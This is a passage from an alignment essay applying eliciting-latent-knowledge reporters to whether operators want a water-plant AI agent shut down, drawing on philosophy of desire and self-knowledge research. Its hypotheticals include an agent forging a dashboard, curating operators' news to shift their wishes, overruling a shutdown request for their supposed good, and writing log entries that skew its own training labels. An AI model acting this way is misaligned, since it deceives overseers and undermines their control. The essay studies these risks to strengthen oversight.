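The people entitled to stop the agent have a similar advantage when the question is about their own wishes. A simulator can predict a contractor's labels from the record, but the record may not be enough to predict an operator's labels about what she wants at that moment. She can want the agent stopped before she has done anything that would appear in the record. To predict her labels, a simulator has to predict her wish, which requires evidence such as the rota. Training would therefore push it towards the same estimate that a direct translator uses.

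Operators have an advantage in labelling their own wishes, because they know what they want. The vault doesn't offer this advantage, since labellers don't know where the diamond is just by being labellers. The advantage depends on people reporting their own wishes correctly, which they don't always do. It also depends on what the reporter has learned to predict. As long as the operators make their wishes obvious, a reporter that predicts what they would say about themselves may give the same answers as one that predicts what anybody would conclude from the logs. If a message later goes missing, the first reporter will do well and the second won't.

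### Three cases

The table uses invented numbers to show when the reporters would agree. In each pair, the predictor's probability comes before the labeller's, and the direct translator's answer comes before the human simulator's.

| Case | Probability of W | Do the operators want the agent stopped? | Probability of W* | Would they if they knew what the agent knows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An operator labels her own present wish | 0.98 / 0.99 | Yes / Yes | 0.98 / 0.99 | Yes / Yes |
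| 2. A stop message is lost | 0.97 / 0.05 | Yes / No | 0.97 / 0.05 | Yes / No |
| 3. A forged dashboard has reassured the operators | 0.03 / 0.02 | No / No | 0.95 / 0.03 | Yes / No |

In case 1, an operator has seen the laboratory results and wants the agent stopped. She is also the labeller, so the verdict matches her wish. The predictor has inferred that wish from her behaviour. The reporters give the same answer, as they do in the vault's training cases, so we can't tell from their answers which reporter training has produced.

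Case 2 repeats the night at the plant, but after reading the rota the agent also finds a draft notice telling residents not to drink the tap water. If operators who want the agent stopped are nineteen times as likely to write such a notice as operators who don't, the predictor's estimate rises from 63% to 97%. The labeller, a contractor, sees an empty inbox and an untouched button. This case most closely matches the frozen camera in the vault, and again only the direct translator reports the hidden fact.

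In case 3, somebody has tampered with the operators' dashboard, and it shows a normal level of chlorine when the real level is dangerous. The operators look at it at 2:10 and see nothing wrong, so they don't want the agent stopped. The direct translator reports this correctly, and so does the human simulator, since the labeller sees the same dashboard and can easily guess what the operators want. Both answers are true, but they don't reveal that the water is unsafe to drink.

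The predictor's 0.95 for W* combines two estimates. It gives a 98% probability that the chlorine level is dangerous, and a 97% probability that the operators will want the agent stopped if the level is dangerous and they learn of it. If the level is safe, they will have no reason to stop the agent, so the probability for W* is 0.98 times 0.97, or about 0.95. The labeller also expects the operators to act on a dangerous level, but trusts the dashboard and puts the chance of one at only 3%, which gives about 0.03.

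### Why honesty about W does not protect deceived operators

In the vault, a thief who tampers with the camera changes what people see and believe but not where the diamond is, so an honest answer about its location exposes the theft. At the plant, the operators' wish depends on what they believe, so a forged dashboard changes the fact being asked about. An honest answer about W doesn't expose the forgery, because the operators really are content.

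So even a complete solution to ELK would not be enough. A perfect direct translator would still answer no in case 3, and would do the same if the agent itself had forged the dashboard. Using the wish as the trigger instead of a button doesn't help, because the forgery takes effect before the operators form the wish.

One remedy is to ask about the water instead. "Is the dashboard showing the real chlorine level?" is an ordinary ELK question. An honest answer would change the operators' minds, and W would become yes. The operators still make the decision, as the owner of the vault does, and the AI only has to report physical facts.

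It is hard for operators to know what to ask. If they trust their dashboard, they may not think to ask whether it is accurate. They could use a standard list of questions, but an agent running a complicated plant knows many facts, and only a few of them would change anyone's mind. A question about W* covers all of these facts at once, but the operators then have to rely on the AI's judgement of which facts matter and how the operators would react to them.

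The operators' reactions to what they see now are also some evidence about W*. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes interpreting people's feedback using a model of what they believe the AI has done. Suppose the operators look at the forged dashboard and praise the agent. They believe it has kept the chlorine at a normal level, so they are approving of a normal level, not of the dangerous dosing that actually took place. Their praise is therefore evidence that they would want the agent stopped if they knew the truth.

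### An answer about W* is a forecast

The operators have not yet reacted to the real chlorine level, so nobody can look up their reaction. The predictor has to add information the operators lack to its model of them, then work out what they would want. This simulates human judgement, as a human simulator also does. In Christiano and colleagues' terms, a human simulator gives what a person would believe, and a direct translator gives what the person should believe. A direct translator that answers a question about W* gives what the operators would want if they believed what they should. It differs from a human simulator in that it models the operators instead of the labeller and uses the predictor's facts instead of the record.

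The forecast can go wrong in more ways than a report about the diamond. The agent might be wrong about the chlorine, or it might be right about the chlorine and wrong about the operators. Yudkowsky has three terms, which he calls ad hoc, for what makes a volition hard to work out:

- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as they are now. The operators in case 3 would need one sentence about the dashboard. They would need much longer if the agent's reason for stopping lay in some chemistry that nobody at the plant had studied.
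- *Spread* is how unpredictable the volition is. On learning that the dashboard is false, the operators might stop the agent in case it has been hacked, or keep it running because its sensors are the only ones they still trust. Which they choose might depend on who is on shift.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. An operator might want the agent stopped whenever it is running and want it running whenever it is stopped.

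A question about W* is fairly safe at short distances with little spread or muddle, as in case 3. Further out, it may no longer have an unambiguous answer, and narrow elicitation was only meant for questions that do. Yudkowsky's rule for cases that are too chaotic is that a young AI shouldn't guess. It should leave the problem alone and call a programmer, or shut itself down in a controlled way.

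An agent could also use W* against the operators. In the story of the mixed-up bottles, they want the agent stopped, but its sensors show that the water is fine. The predictor may honestly predict that they would let the agent continue if they knew what it knows. An agent that acted on this prediction would overrule them for their own good. Yudkowsky warns people against treating their friends this way. He argues that a helpful person shouldn't go beyond what the friend would readily agree to, and should accept the friend's decision if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees. At the plant, the agent could show the operators the sensor readings. If they still want it stopped, either the prediction was wrong or they don't believe the readings.

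Yudkowsky, though, would let an extrapolated volition prevent something on much weaker evidence than he would require for it to make something happen. By that standard, a W* of yes could be a good reason to stop an agent even when its operators are content to let it run, but a W* of no would be a poor reason to keep it running when they want it stopped.

### Future wishes, altered wishes and disagreements

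An operator may know what she wants now but have little idea what she will want at 6 a.m. Her label for the later question is a forecast, so the reporters can disagree even though she is labelling her own wish. The answer also depends on what the agent does in the meantime. She might be 90% likely to want it stopped by six if it keeps adding chlorine at the present rate, but 10% likely if it corrects the dose, so whoever writes the question has to specify which case it covers.

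Christiano and colleagues rely on predictions of this kind in a rough plan for guiding a powerful AI. A person chooses between possible versions of themselves a day later, such as the one who results if the AI locks the door tonight and the one who results if it doesn't. The chosen version picks a successor in the same way, and after many rounds the AI acts on the final version's preferences. Since none of these versions exist yet, the AI has to predict what they would say. Christiano and colleagues aren't sure an AI could answer so many conditional questions, but they note that any system that plans far ahead has to consider similar ones.

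A wish altered by manipulation is harder to deal with than one based on a false belief. Suppose that over several months the agent chooses which accurate news reports the operators see, until they care less about water quality than about avoiding interruptions. They now want the agent to continue, and they still would if they knew the chlorine level, so both W and W* may be no. If the agent also told them that it had been selecting their news, they might be angry and change their minds, or they might feel that the news had taught them something.

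Christiano and colleagues expect narrow elicitation to catch crude interference but not subtle manipulation. If Bob says that Paris is the capital of France because a tiny machine is controlling his neurons, a reporter that says he learned it at school is wrong. But in another of their examples, a person watches a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer, and five years later decides to devote their life to making paperclips. The person can review the whole process and find nothing wrong with it.

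Their tentative answer is to compare many possible futures. The person had no strong preference beforehand about which advertisement to watch. In nearly all of the futures where they watch a different one, they think filling the world with paperclips is a bad idea. That makes the single future where they like it suspicious, even if nobody can explain how the advertisement worked. Similarly, someone could ask what the operators would want after reading most of the other selections of news they might have read.

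Averaging can mislead too. Christiano and colleagues imagine that most possible atmospheres would slowly drive people mad. The sane people who breathe ordinary air would then be the exception, and an average would give more weight to the mad ones. They also suggest that the people living in a future should not be the ones who judge it, so that an AI gains nothing by making them easy to please. For the plant, this might mean asking what last year's operators would have thought of tonight's events.

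So far the operators have all wanted the same thing. Now suppose there are three operators who may disagree, and the predictor gives probabilities of 90%, 60% and 20% that each wants the agent stopped. If their wishes are independent, the probability that at least one wants a stop is about 97%, the probability that a majority does is 62%, and the probability that all three do is 11%. The honest answer to "Do the operators want the agent stopped?" is therefore yes if "the operators" means at least one of them or a majority, and no if it means all three, even though the predictor's beliefs about each person are the same in every case.

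The designers have to decide in advance what counts as the operators wanting to stop the agent, and tell the labellers. If the designers meant that any one operator could stop the agent and a labeller assumes that it takes a majority, they will disagree about some cases even when they agree on all the facts. Yudkowsky's scheme considers how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong and clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%. This rule would be hard to apply to three people on a night shift, because the predictor would have to estimate how much each of them cares as well as what each of them wants.

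## Is there a fact about the operators' wish for the reporter to get right?

Even if only one operator is on duty, her wish may not be a definite fact in the way the diamond's location is. She may be ambivalent, or people may mean different things by "want". If there is no fact about what she wants, it makes little sense to complain that a human simulator gets it wrong.

### When does a predictor know better?

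Christiano and colleagues don't have a formal definition of knowledge. To show that a model knew a better answer than the one it gave, they look for seven features in an example. None of the seven is strictly necessary, but an example with all of them makes a strong case. The table applies them to the night of the lost message, when the operator wants the agent stopped and the reporter answers that she doesn't.

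| Feature | Does the operator's wish have it? |
|---|---|
| The question is unambiguously about something out in the world | Yes if she has made up her mind; doubtful if she is torn, or if "want" is unclear |
| The two answers are very different | Yes |
| The thing has observable effects that people roughly understand | Yes if she acts on her wish; doubtful if she keeps it to herself |
| The AI understands how people use the relevant words | Probably, if it can predict how staff talk about stopping it |
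| The thing matters to the predictor's loss | Yes if her wish changes what the sensors and messages will show |
| Something in the AI's computation tracks the thing, which lowers the loss | Doubtful, because it might track something that usually goes with the wish |
| On this occasion, the same tracking gives a lower loss than if the other answer were right | Yes, if the wish is what the computation tracks |

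An operator's wish is in the operator's head, but it still counts as a fact about the agent's surroundings, because the operator's mind is part of those surroundings, just as the pumps are. Christiano and colleagues want questions about objective properties of the AI's surroundings, and they avoid questions about what the AI is trying to do or whether it is lying.

An example with invented numbers shows how the operator's wish could affect the predictor's loss. The predictor has to forecast whether somebody will switch the pumps to manual control before 3 a.m. This is 80% likely if the operator wants the agent stopped and 2% likely if she doesn't. The predictor gives a 97% probability that she does, so its forecast is 0.97 × 0.8 + 0.03 × 0.02, or about 78%. Suppose its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happens. The average loss is then about 0.50 if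 she wants the agent stopped and about 1.47 if she doesn't. The loss is lower in the first case because the predictor is right about her wish, or about something closely connected with it.

That something could be the operator's belief about whether the chlorine is too high. A predictor that tracked only this belief might make the same forecast, because operators who think the chlorine is too high nearly always want the agent stopped. Her belief and her wish don't go together when she sees a high reading but wants the agent to keep running while she checks the instrument. If the training data contain few such nights, training will do little to make the predictor represent her wish separately, and a reporter that read its internal states would find her belief instead.

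Christiano and colleagues think that narrow elicitation may be enough for safety even though it leaves out hard questions. If an AI keeps people safe, they can work out later what they want in the long run. If it has become unclear whether people are alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong, so the AI doesn't need to answer correctly in unclear cases. This reasoning doesn't apply very well to wishes about shutdown, because an operator can be unsure whether she wants a machine stopped even when nothing has gone wrong.

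### The cause behind the behaviour

The case of Bob suggests that we can say what makes an answer about a mental state correct without first knowing how brains work. Bob says that Paris is the capital of France because a tiny machine controls his neurons. Christiano and colleagues point out that the usual explanation, that he knows the capital and is inclined to be honest, refers to some process in his brain, whatever its details. The machine has replaced that process, so the explanation is false.

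They contrast this with a case where Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says "7". Nobody expects a reason for that choice beyond randomness. Even if tiny machines had nudged one of his neurons, a reporter could still call the answer random, because people have no more detailed explanation that this would contradict.

Suppose an operator types "stop". People would usually explain this by saying that she has read the laboratory results and wants the agent stopped. If a device moved her fingers, that explanation is false, and so is a report, based on the typed word, that she wants the agent stopped. When someone has reasons for a wish, as people usually do for wanting a machine stopped, there is a fact to get right, even if nobody can describe it in terms of neurons. There may be much less of a fact about which of two identical pumps she wants if someone makes her choose and she picks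 one arbitrarily.

The concept of wanting could also turn out to be a poor one. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that knows viruses cause flu, while the people questioning it blame miasma, or bad air. If ten guests fall ill after a party and miasma is people's only explanation for that pattern, they would want the AI to say that miasma was present. But if someone poisoned the guests, they would want it to say that there was no miasma, because the illnesses only resemble those they blame on miasma.

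Perhaps a future psychology will replace the concept of wanting, as germ theory replaced miasma. Asked whether the operators want to stop the agent, a reporter could still answer yes when the process that normally leads operators to call in engineers and write warnings is at work. It should answer no when the plant's staff do all the same things as part of an emergency drill.

But Christiano and colleagues wouldn't accept a case about miasma as proof that a method had failed, because the concept is too vague to support unambiguous answers. The concept of wanting seems much clearer. People use it all day to predict what their coworkers will do, and they're usually right.

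A clear fact about what an operator wants doesn't help a reporter if the predictor doesn't track that fact. Christiano and colleagues imagine such a predictor, an AI that forecasts society without representing anyone's preferences. Since it can predict the operator's next message, its computation must carry some information about her. That information might be enough to work out what she wants, or it might cover only what she will write. In the second case, the predictor has no belief about her wish for a reporter to translate, even though she has a wish.

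### When the AI has no matching variable

The post *The Pointers Problem*, by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, describes a general version of this difficulty. People mostly care about things in their own models of the world, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. These are latent variables, yet people care about the things themselves, not their own estimates of them. Someone whose friend went missing ten years ago may want the friend to be living happily, not just to believe it.

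An AI that is supposed to help has to find out what these variables correspond to in its own model. Sometimes there is a good match, as with trees, which grow all over the Earth and have enough in common that even an alien could notice that examining one reveals something about others. But some people care about the happiness of ghosts, and an accurate model of the world has no ghosts in it. The AI may therefore make wrong predictions if it uses the human model, while its own model may lack the things people care about.

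When the variable is a wish, the match can fail for the wanting or for the thing wanted. An AI can correctly report that Alice wants her grandmother's ghost to be at peace, even though there is no ghost. The AI needs something in its model that corresponds to wanting, but it can describe what she wants in her own words. It would need to find something that corresponds to the ghost only if it tried to fulfil her wish.

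The operator's wish could have a similar gap. She thinks of "the agent" as one program on one server. Suppose the predictor's model contains forty processes at three sites, and a timer that will keep adding chlorine on a schedule the agent set last week. The predictor can be certain that she wants "the agent" stopped, even though she has no particular set of processes in mind. The honest answer about W is yes, but that doesn't settle whether the timer should stop too.

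The gap causes more trouble for W*, which depends on how the operator would react if she knew about the forty processes. Someone whose whole morality rests on pleasing the ghosts of their ancestors might learn that there are no ghosts. An AI might predict their first reaction, but they may not trust that reaction as a guide to what they valued, and may want time to think or help from someone wiser. Similarly, the operator's first response to learning about the processes might differ from the one she would stand by after an hour's thought. W* has a definite value only if the designers have said which response counts.

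Even the operators' wish may not correspond to a single variable in the predictor. Many psychologists think depression is a cluster of problems that reinforce one another, with no single hidden condition causing them. A model can include a variable for depression with arrows to each symptom, or leave it out and connect the symptoms directly. Likewise, a predictor could have a variable for the operators' wish with arrows to the callout, the warning notice and the message, or it could connect these events directly. Without that variable, a reporter can't look up the wish and has to construct an answer from the connections.

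It is better to judge a reporter's answers by whether they track what the operators want, in the ordinary sense of "want", than by whether they agree with people's own estimates. Checking for agreement would reward a reporter for telling people what they already think, as a human simulator does. A patient may believe that an outstanding psychiatrist can tell how depressed they are better than they can themselves, even if they can't understand the psychiatrist's theory of depression. The operators could trust a reporter in a similar way if they had good evidence that its answers matched their wishes more closely than a contractor's guesses did. If no adequate translation exists, it would be better for the reporter to give no answer than to give the least bad one.

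### What might wanting be?

Philosophers disagree about what wanting is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. A person can have this disposition without acting on it. Janet, for example, may want a mango but not enough to go to the shop.

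The rival theories can disagree about a single operator. Suppose she is at the end of a double shift and believes she ought to stop the agent. She keeps thinking about the laboratory results, and she is about to phone the control room. But she dreads stopping the agent, because she will then have to run the pumps by hand until morning.

| What wanting something is | Does she want the agent stopped? |
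|---|---|
| Being disposed to do what one believes will bring it about | Yes |
| Being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be so, and displeasure when it doesn't | Probably not |
| Believing that it is good | Yes |
| Having one's attention keep returning to reasons in its favour | Yes |
| Using the idea of it to drive a kind of unconscious learning from rewards | Her story doesn't settle this |

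Some philosophers would add that a sense of obligation can move people to act without any desire. The designers of a shutdown rule can avoid most of this dispute by deciding what they need W to cover. They would surely want the agent to stop for this operator, so W should include reluctant decisions as well as cravings and hopes.

For comparing reporters, it matters more whether a wish is an inner state with its own causal role. The philosophers Carolyn Morillo and Timothy Schroeder start from the idea that desire is whatever natural process produces the effects people associate with it. Both identify it with the brain's reward system, which releases dopamine. Morillo thinks this system's activity is pleasure and that episodes of pleasure are desires, whereas Schroeder thinks the system causes pleasure and that desires consist in its role in learning. On Schroeder's theory, a creature that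 could neither move nor feel might still want things.

If a theory like this is right, someone could observe everything the operator does and still be wrong about what she wants. A human simulator could be wrong too, however good the observer it imitates. The operator's wish would then be like the diamond, whose location doesn't depend on what anyone concludes from the video.

But the less a wish shows in behaviour, the less it helps a predictor to track it. A wish that never affects the sensor readings or messages doesn't affect the predictor's loss, so training doesn't push the predictor to form a belief about it. If operators can hide a wish completely, the human simulator can certainly be wrong about it, but the direct translator may have no more accurate answer to report.

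### If a wish is what an interpreter would attribute

Other philosophers tie mental states much more closely to the judgements of an observer. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) tries to keep something from each of two opposing views. On the first, asking whether a person has a certain belief is like asking whether they have a certain virus. On the second, it is like asking whether they have style, where the answer depends partly on who is asking.

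Dennett says we usually predict what a person will do by treating them as a rational agent. We work out what they ought to believe and want, given their situation, then predict that they will act accordingly. On his view, really believing something just means that the belief appears in the interpretation that best predicts the person. We can choose whether to use this strategy, but how well it works is an objective fact.

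Dennett defends this with a story, based on an objection by Robert Nozick, about Martians who predict human behaviour by calculating the movements of particles. They can forecast exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move to order 500 shares. But the stockbroker could place the same order in countless other ways, with different movements and the same effect on the market. If the Martians don't see this, they have missed a real pattern. A predictor at the plant that worked like the Martians could forecast every keystroke without a variable for the operator's wish, but by Dennett's standard there would still be a fact about what she wanted.

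A pattern can be a proper subject of study even if there is no separate object behind it. The post *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* describes a computer-generated video of an invented object called a squirgle. No squirgle exists outside the video, but viewers can still recognise it when it reappears, predict that a shiny spot will stay where it is, and discover a scratch they hadn't noticed. An agent could learn about an operator's wishes in much the same way, without assuming that each wish is a separate item in her brain.

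Alex Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, examines a bolder claim that he finds in the work of both Dennett and Donald Davidson. On this view, a person believes or desires something if and only if a suitably informed Ideal Interpreter would judge that they do. This is supposed to be true as a matter of principle, not because the interpreter happens to be good at the job. The interpreter can't start with a list of the person's thoughts, since that would make the claim trivial.

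Byrne describes Dennett's interpreter as an invisible onlooker who watches someone closely, perhaps with hidden cameras, and applies our everyday methods of interpretation without ever making a mistake. Davidson's interpreter is more like a scientist visiting a strange land, who has to work out what people mean and believe from evidence such as which sentences they accept when it is raining.

If this claim is true, a human simulator can't be wrong about W when the labeller is the Ideal Interpreter and the record contains everything the interpreter needs. The simulator gives the labeller's verdict on the record, and that verdict would then match W by definition. A direct translator could still be wrong if the predictor misunderstood the operator. The vault is different, since nobody thinks that whether a diamond is on its pedestal depends on what a well-placed observer would judge.

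This doesn't help an ordinary simulator at the plant, which imitates a contractor with an empty inbox and a poor understanding of what night callouts mean. An interpretivist, who accepts the bold claim, and a realist, who thinks that a wish is an inner state, would agree that the contractor is wrong about the lost message. They would disagree about how much developers could achieve by training labellers better and showing them more, because the interpretivist thinks a sufficiently well-informed and skilful labeller can't be wrong about a wish, while the realist thinks even that labeller might miss one.

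They needn't disagree about the device that moves the operator's fingers. Byrne discusses a similar case by Christopher Peacocke, in which a computer on Mars controls a human body that has no brain. The body behaves just as a person would, but Peacocke says it has no beliefs or desires. Byrne isn't sure Peacocke is right, but notes that an interpretivist could accept his conclusion by telling the interpreter what is inside the body. An interpreter at the plant could likewise know about the device.

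### Wishes that never show

Byrne objects to the bold claim by describing someone walking alone through a forest who sees a rabbit, shows no sign of noticing it, and soon forgets it. The walker clearly believed for a moment that there was a rabbit ahead, but an onlooker would have no way to tell. Similarly, the operator at the plant could read the laboratory results at 2:10 and want the agent stopped. Before she can do anything, the school calls about her son, and she forgets about the agent. It seems that at 2:11 she did want it stopped, although an interpreter could not tell this from anything she did that night.

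An interpretivist could suppose that the interpreter also knows what the operator would have done in other circumstances. For example, if a colleague had asked the operator at 2:11, she would have said that the agent had to stop. Byrne objects that ordinary people and visiting scientists don't know a huge number of such facts, and can't learn them by watching what someone actually does. An interpreter who knew them would no longer be an idealised version of either.

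Forecasting often requires working out how people would respond to different events. So if the operator's wish at 2:11 depends on what she would have said, the predictor may have good evidence about it when the labeller has none. A repaired version of interpretivism could therefore give developers another reason to prefer a direct translator.

Watching can also change what someone thinks. Byrne imagines a person with extraordinary senses who believes, on excellent evidence, that nobody is observing them. If an interpreter arrived, they would notice and stop believing it. Similarly, an operator might want the agent stopped only because she thinks nobody is monitoring it overnight. If an interpreter sat down in the control room to study her, she would be content to let it run. The interpreter would correctly judge that she was content, but miss the wish she had while alone.

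Behaviour also doesn't guarantee that a mental state is present. Someone who reaches for a cup may secretly think it is an illusion and be playing along. An operator who calls in engineers and drafts a warning might only be testing her staff. To rule this out, the interpreter would have to know how she would act in other circumstances, which raises the same difficulty as the forgotten wish.

Byrne thinks the objections to interpretivism are conclusive when taken together. They seem to show that an interpreter who knows only what people actually do can miss some of their wishes, but they don't show that wishes are inner states of the kind Schroeder describes. Byrne's arguments are compatible with the view that all the facts about someone's mind depend on how they are disposed to behave. Even on that view, a simulator could be wrong about the operator's wish, because the labeller may not know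 how the operator is disposed to behave.

### When she hasn't made up her mind

In some cases, there may be no correct answer for either reporter to give. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that a sentence has no single correct translation into another language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that he meant there is nothing further to find, not that the correct translation is hard to find. Davidson accepted a similar conclusion about interpreting what people say.

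Suppose the operator types "stop", deletes it, calls in an engineer and tells a colleague that she will decide in the morning. Perhaps she wants the agent stopped but is afraid of her manager, or perhaps she wants it to keep running with somebody on hand. If wishes are inner states, her brain may contain the answer even if nobody can find it. Dennett would say that if both interpretations predict her behaviour equally well, and better than any other, there may be no fact about which is right, and the absence of such a fact would itself be objective.

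Dennett thinks two radically different interpretations of a person almost never work equally well. But he also says the strategy doesn't clearly settle what someone believes in some familiar cases, such as when they seem to hold contradictory beliefs or to be deceiving themselves. Conflicting wishes about stopping a machine are probably at least as common.

A reporter that gives only a probability for yes would handle these cases badly. An answer of 50% could mean that the predictor gives even odds to yes and no, or that it gives a high probability to her being undecided. Byrne suggests that an interpreter facing real indeterminacy should report it. The reporter could do this if it had a third possible answer, "undecided". For example, if a predictor gave 10% to yes, 10% to no and 80% to undecided, the honest answer under Friedl and colleagues' definition would be "undecided", the most probable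 of the three. A human simulator could still get this wrong, because the contractor, looking at an empty inbox, would say that she was happy to let the agent run.

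## Can operators' statements about their own wishes serve as training labels?

When an operator has made up her mind, developers can ask her what she wants and use her answer as a label. If operators know their own wishes and report them correctly, labels for W should be easier to get than labels for most hidden facts.

### Taking her word for it

When someone sincerely says what they want, other people normally accept it without asking for evidence. Philosophers call this first-person authority. It means that others need a good reason to overrule the person, not that the person is infallible. Philosophers have offered several explanations of where this authority comes from.

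One view is that people detect their own mental states with something like an inner sense. Self-reports would then be reliable in the way eyesight is, and researchers could measure how often the reports are wrong.

Gareth Evans pointed out that people often answer questions about their own minds by thinking about the world. Someone who wonders whether they believe a war is coming thinks about armies and governments. Similarly, an operator who wonders whether she wants the agent stopped may look at the laboratory results and consider whether the agent ought to stop. Richard Moran adds that she makes up her mind in reaching a conclusion. Her answer then has authority because it partly determines what she wants.

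Davidson's explanation is that a listener has to interpret a speaker's words and may get them wrong, but speakers can't in general be wrong about what their own words mean. An operator who sincerely says "I want it stopped" doesn't need to interpret her own words to know which wish she is expressing.

Moran's account suggests that an operator who hasn't thought about the agent all evening may form a wish only because somebody asks about it. Her label is then correct for the moment after the question but may be wrong for the moment before. All these explanations cover only sincere statements, so developers could still get false labels from an operator who knows what she wants but says something else.

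### Wrong about why

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued against trusting people's accounts of their own minds. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers looked at four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when interviewers suggested it.

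Nisbett and Wilson think people explain their choices by working out what would plausibly have caused them, using theories they share with everyone else. They tested this with a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a baby drowns. Some students read the passage with a description of the baby's messy crib, and others read it without. Both groups found it equally moving, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had made the passage more moving. Those who hadn't read it predicted the same effect, so the readers' reports about themselves were no better than an outsider's guess.

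So an operator's label about her own reasons may contain little that a contractor couldn't have supplied. But Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and they acknowledge that their studies don't show that people could never be accurate. People did much better in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, which studied choices between options with several features. Participants said how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained their choices. The average correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across the studies.

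An operator's mistake about her reasons doesn't make a label for W wrong. The shoppers were wrong about why they preferred a pair of stockings, but they did prefer it. If an operator wants the agent stopped mainly because the chlorine warning was the last item on her screen, but says she is worried about the local school, "yes" is still the correct label. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know more about their own emotions, evaluations and plans than observers do.

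Her reasons matter more for W*. If the designers use them to predict which facts would change her mind, they will look for facts about the school, even though rearranging the screen might have had more effect.

### Wrong about whether

Other experiments in Nisbett and Wilson's review suggest that people can also be wrong about the states themselves. In one, by Valins and Ray, people who feared snakes looked at slides while listening to what they believed were their own heartbeats. The beats sped up before electric shocks but not when a snake appeared. These people later went closer to a live boa constrictor than others who knew the sounds were just noise, but they didn't describe themselves as less afraid. In most of the similar studies in the review, the experiment also changed what people did without changing what they said about their feelings.

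If their fear had fallen, they had failed to notice a change in their own minds. But perhaps their fear hadn't fallen, and something else made them bolder. The same doubt would arise at the plant if an operator said she was content with the agent and then behaved as though she wasn't.

People are also bad at predicting what they will do. Latané and Darley found in experiments that the more bystanders there are, the less likely any one of them is to help somebody in distress. When they described the experiments to other people, those people predicted that the presence of others would not affect their own behavior. An operator who says she would stop the agent as soon as she saw a bad reading may be just as wrong about what she would do in a crowded control room.

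The operator's statement is a forecast, so a mistake in it would corrupt a label about the future, not one about what she wants now. Labels for W are also harder to check because people don't always act on their intentions. Developers can't rely on waiting to see whether she presses the button, because she may want the agent stopped but hold back when she sees three colleagues doing nothing.

### When somebody changes the answer

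Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to test how well people keep track of their own choices. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter secretly handed over the face that the person had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and at most 26% by any measure, a failure the researchers called choice blindness. Many explained the choice they hadn't made, sometimes by pointing to features that only the rejected face had.

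People can also fail to notice when their stated opinions have been changed. During the 2010 Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues asked voters about twelve issues and secretly reversed some of their answers (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013). The voters corrected only 22% of the reversed answers they had to explain, and 92% of the voters accepted an overall score that put them in the wrong political camp.

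How often people detect or correct the changes depends a lot on the study design. In *Depolarizing American voters* (Strandberg, Olson and colleagues, 2020), voters corrected 12% of the altered ratings they discussed. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, participants detected 40.5% of the changes, and in *Self-delivered misinformation*, participants corrected 61%.

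The researchers in these experiments treat a person's first answer as their real choice and measure how well the person defends it later, so the results don't show that first answers are wrong. They are a reason to be wary of one way of collecting labels. Suppose the labelling software shows an operator this entry: "At 2:10 you were content for the agent to continue. Please say why." She may well supply a reason even if the entry is wrong. If the agent writes these entries, it can influence its own training labels.

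Showing people an altered version of their answer might also change what they want. In Hall and colleagues' study, voters who saw false scores moved an average of 16 points towards the other side on a 100-point scale of voting intention, compared with about 2 points in a control group. If a voter's preference has really changed, their report of the new preference is a correct label. But this shift has not always been replicated. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues repeated the experiment in Argentina (*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, 2017). People there missed more than half of the changes to their answers, but in the face-to-face version, nobody who had named a candidate switched to the other one.

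People may also notice more than they admit. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) measured people's pupils as they chose between pictures on a screen. Pupils tend to widen when something surprises us, and they widened after swaps whether or not the person said anything. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people often detect a swap but hesitate to mention it, perhaps because they think they pressed the wrong key or feel awkward speaking up.

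This is reassuring about self-knowledge but doesn't help much with labels. If an operator sees that an entry is wrong and lets it stand, the reporter trains on a false label, just as it would if she had believed the entry.

### "Carry on"

Suppose an operator doesn't like to admit problems in front of the plant manager. When the operator wants the agent stopped but the manager is in the room, she says "carry on" 80% of the time. When she doesn't want it stopped, she always says "carry on". The agent can see from the rota whether the manager is on site.

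One night, the chlorine is high and the manager is there. The predictor gives a 90% probability that she wants the agent stopped. The probability that she will say so in her label is only 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%. Over a hundred such nights, a reporter that answers honestly will match about 18 labels, while one that predicts what she will say will match about 82.

In Friedl and colleagues' terms, this mistake is learnable, because the agent's best guess about the wish differs from its best guess about the label. The table compares this case with other invented ones.

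| Case | Probability that she wants a stop | Probability that her label says so | Honest answer | Answer most likely to match the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is alone and says what she wants | 90% | 90% | Yes | Yes |
| The manager is present, and she hides a wish to stop 80% of the time | 90% | 18% | Yes | No |
| She presses the wrong key 20% of the time, whatever she wants | 90% | 74% | Yes | Yes |
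| She hides a wish to stop 30% of the time, at random | 63% | 44% | Yes | No |

Pressing the wrong key does little harm because it is equally likely whether or not she wants a stop. As long as she does it less than half the time, the more probable wish is also the more probable label. Errors in only one direction do more harm. In the last case, she sometimes hides a wish to stop but never reports one she doesn't have. Nobody can predict on which nights she will hide it, but "no" is still the more probable label whenever the evidence makes it only moderately probable that she wants a stop. This is also a learnable mistake under Friedl and colleagues' definition.

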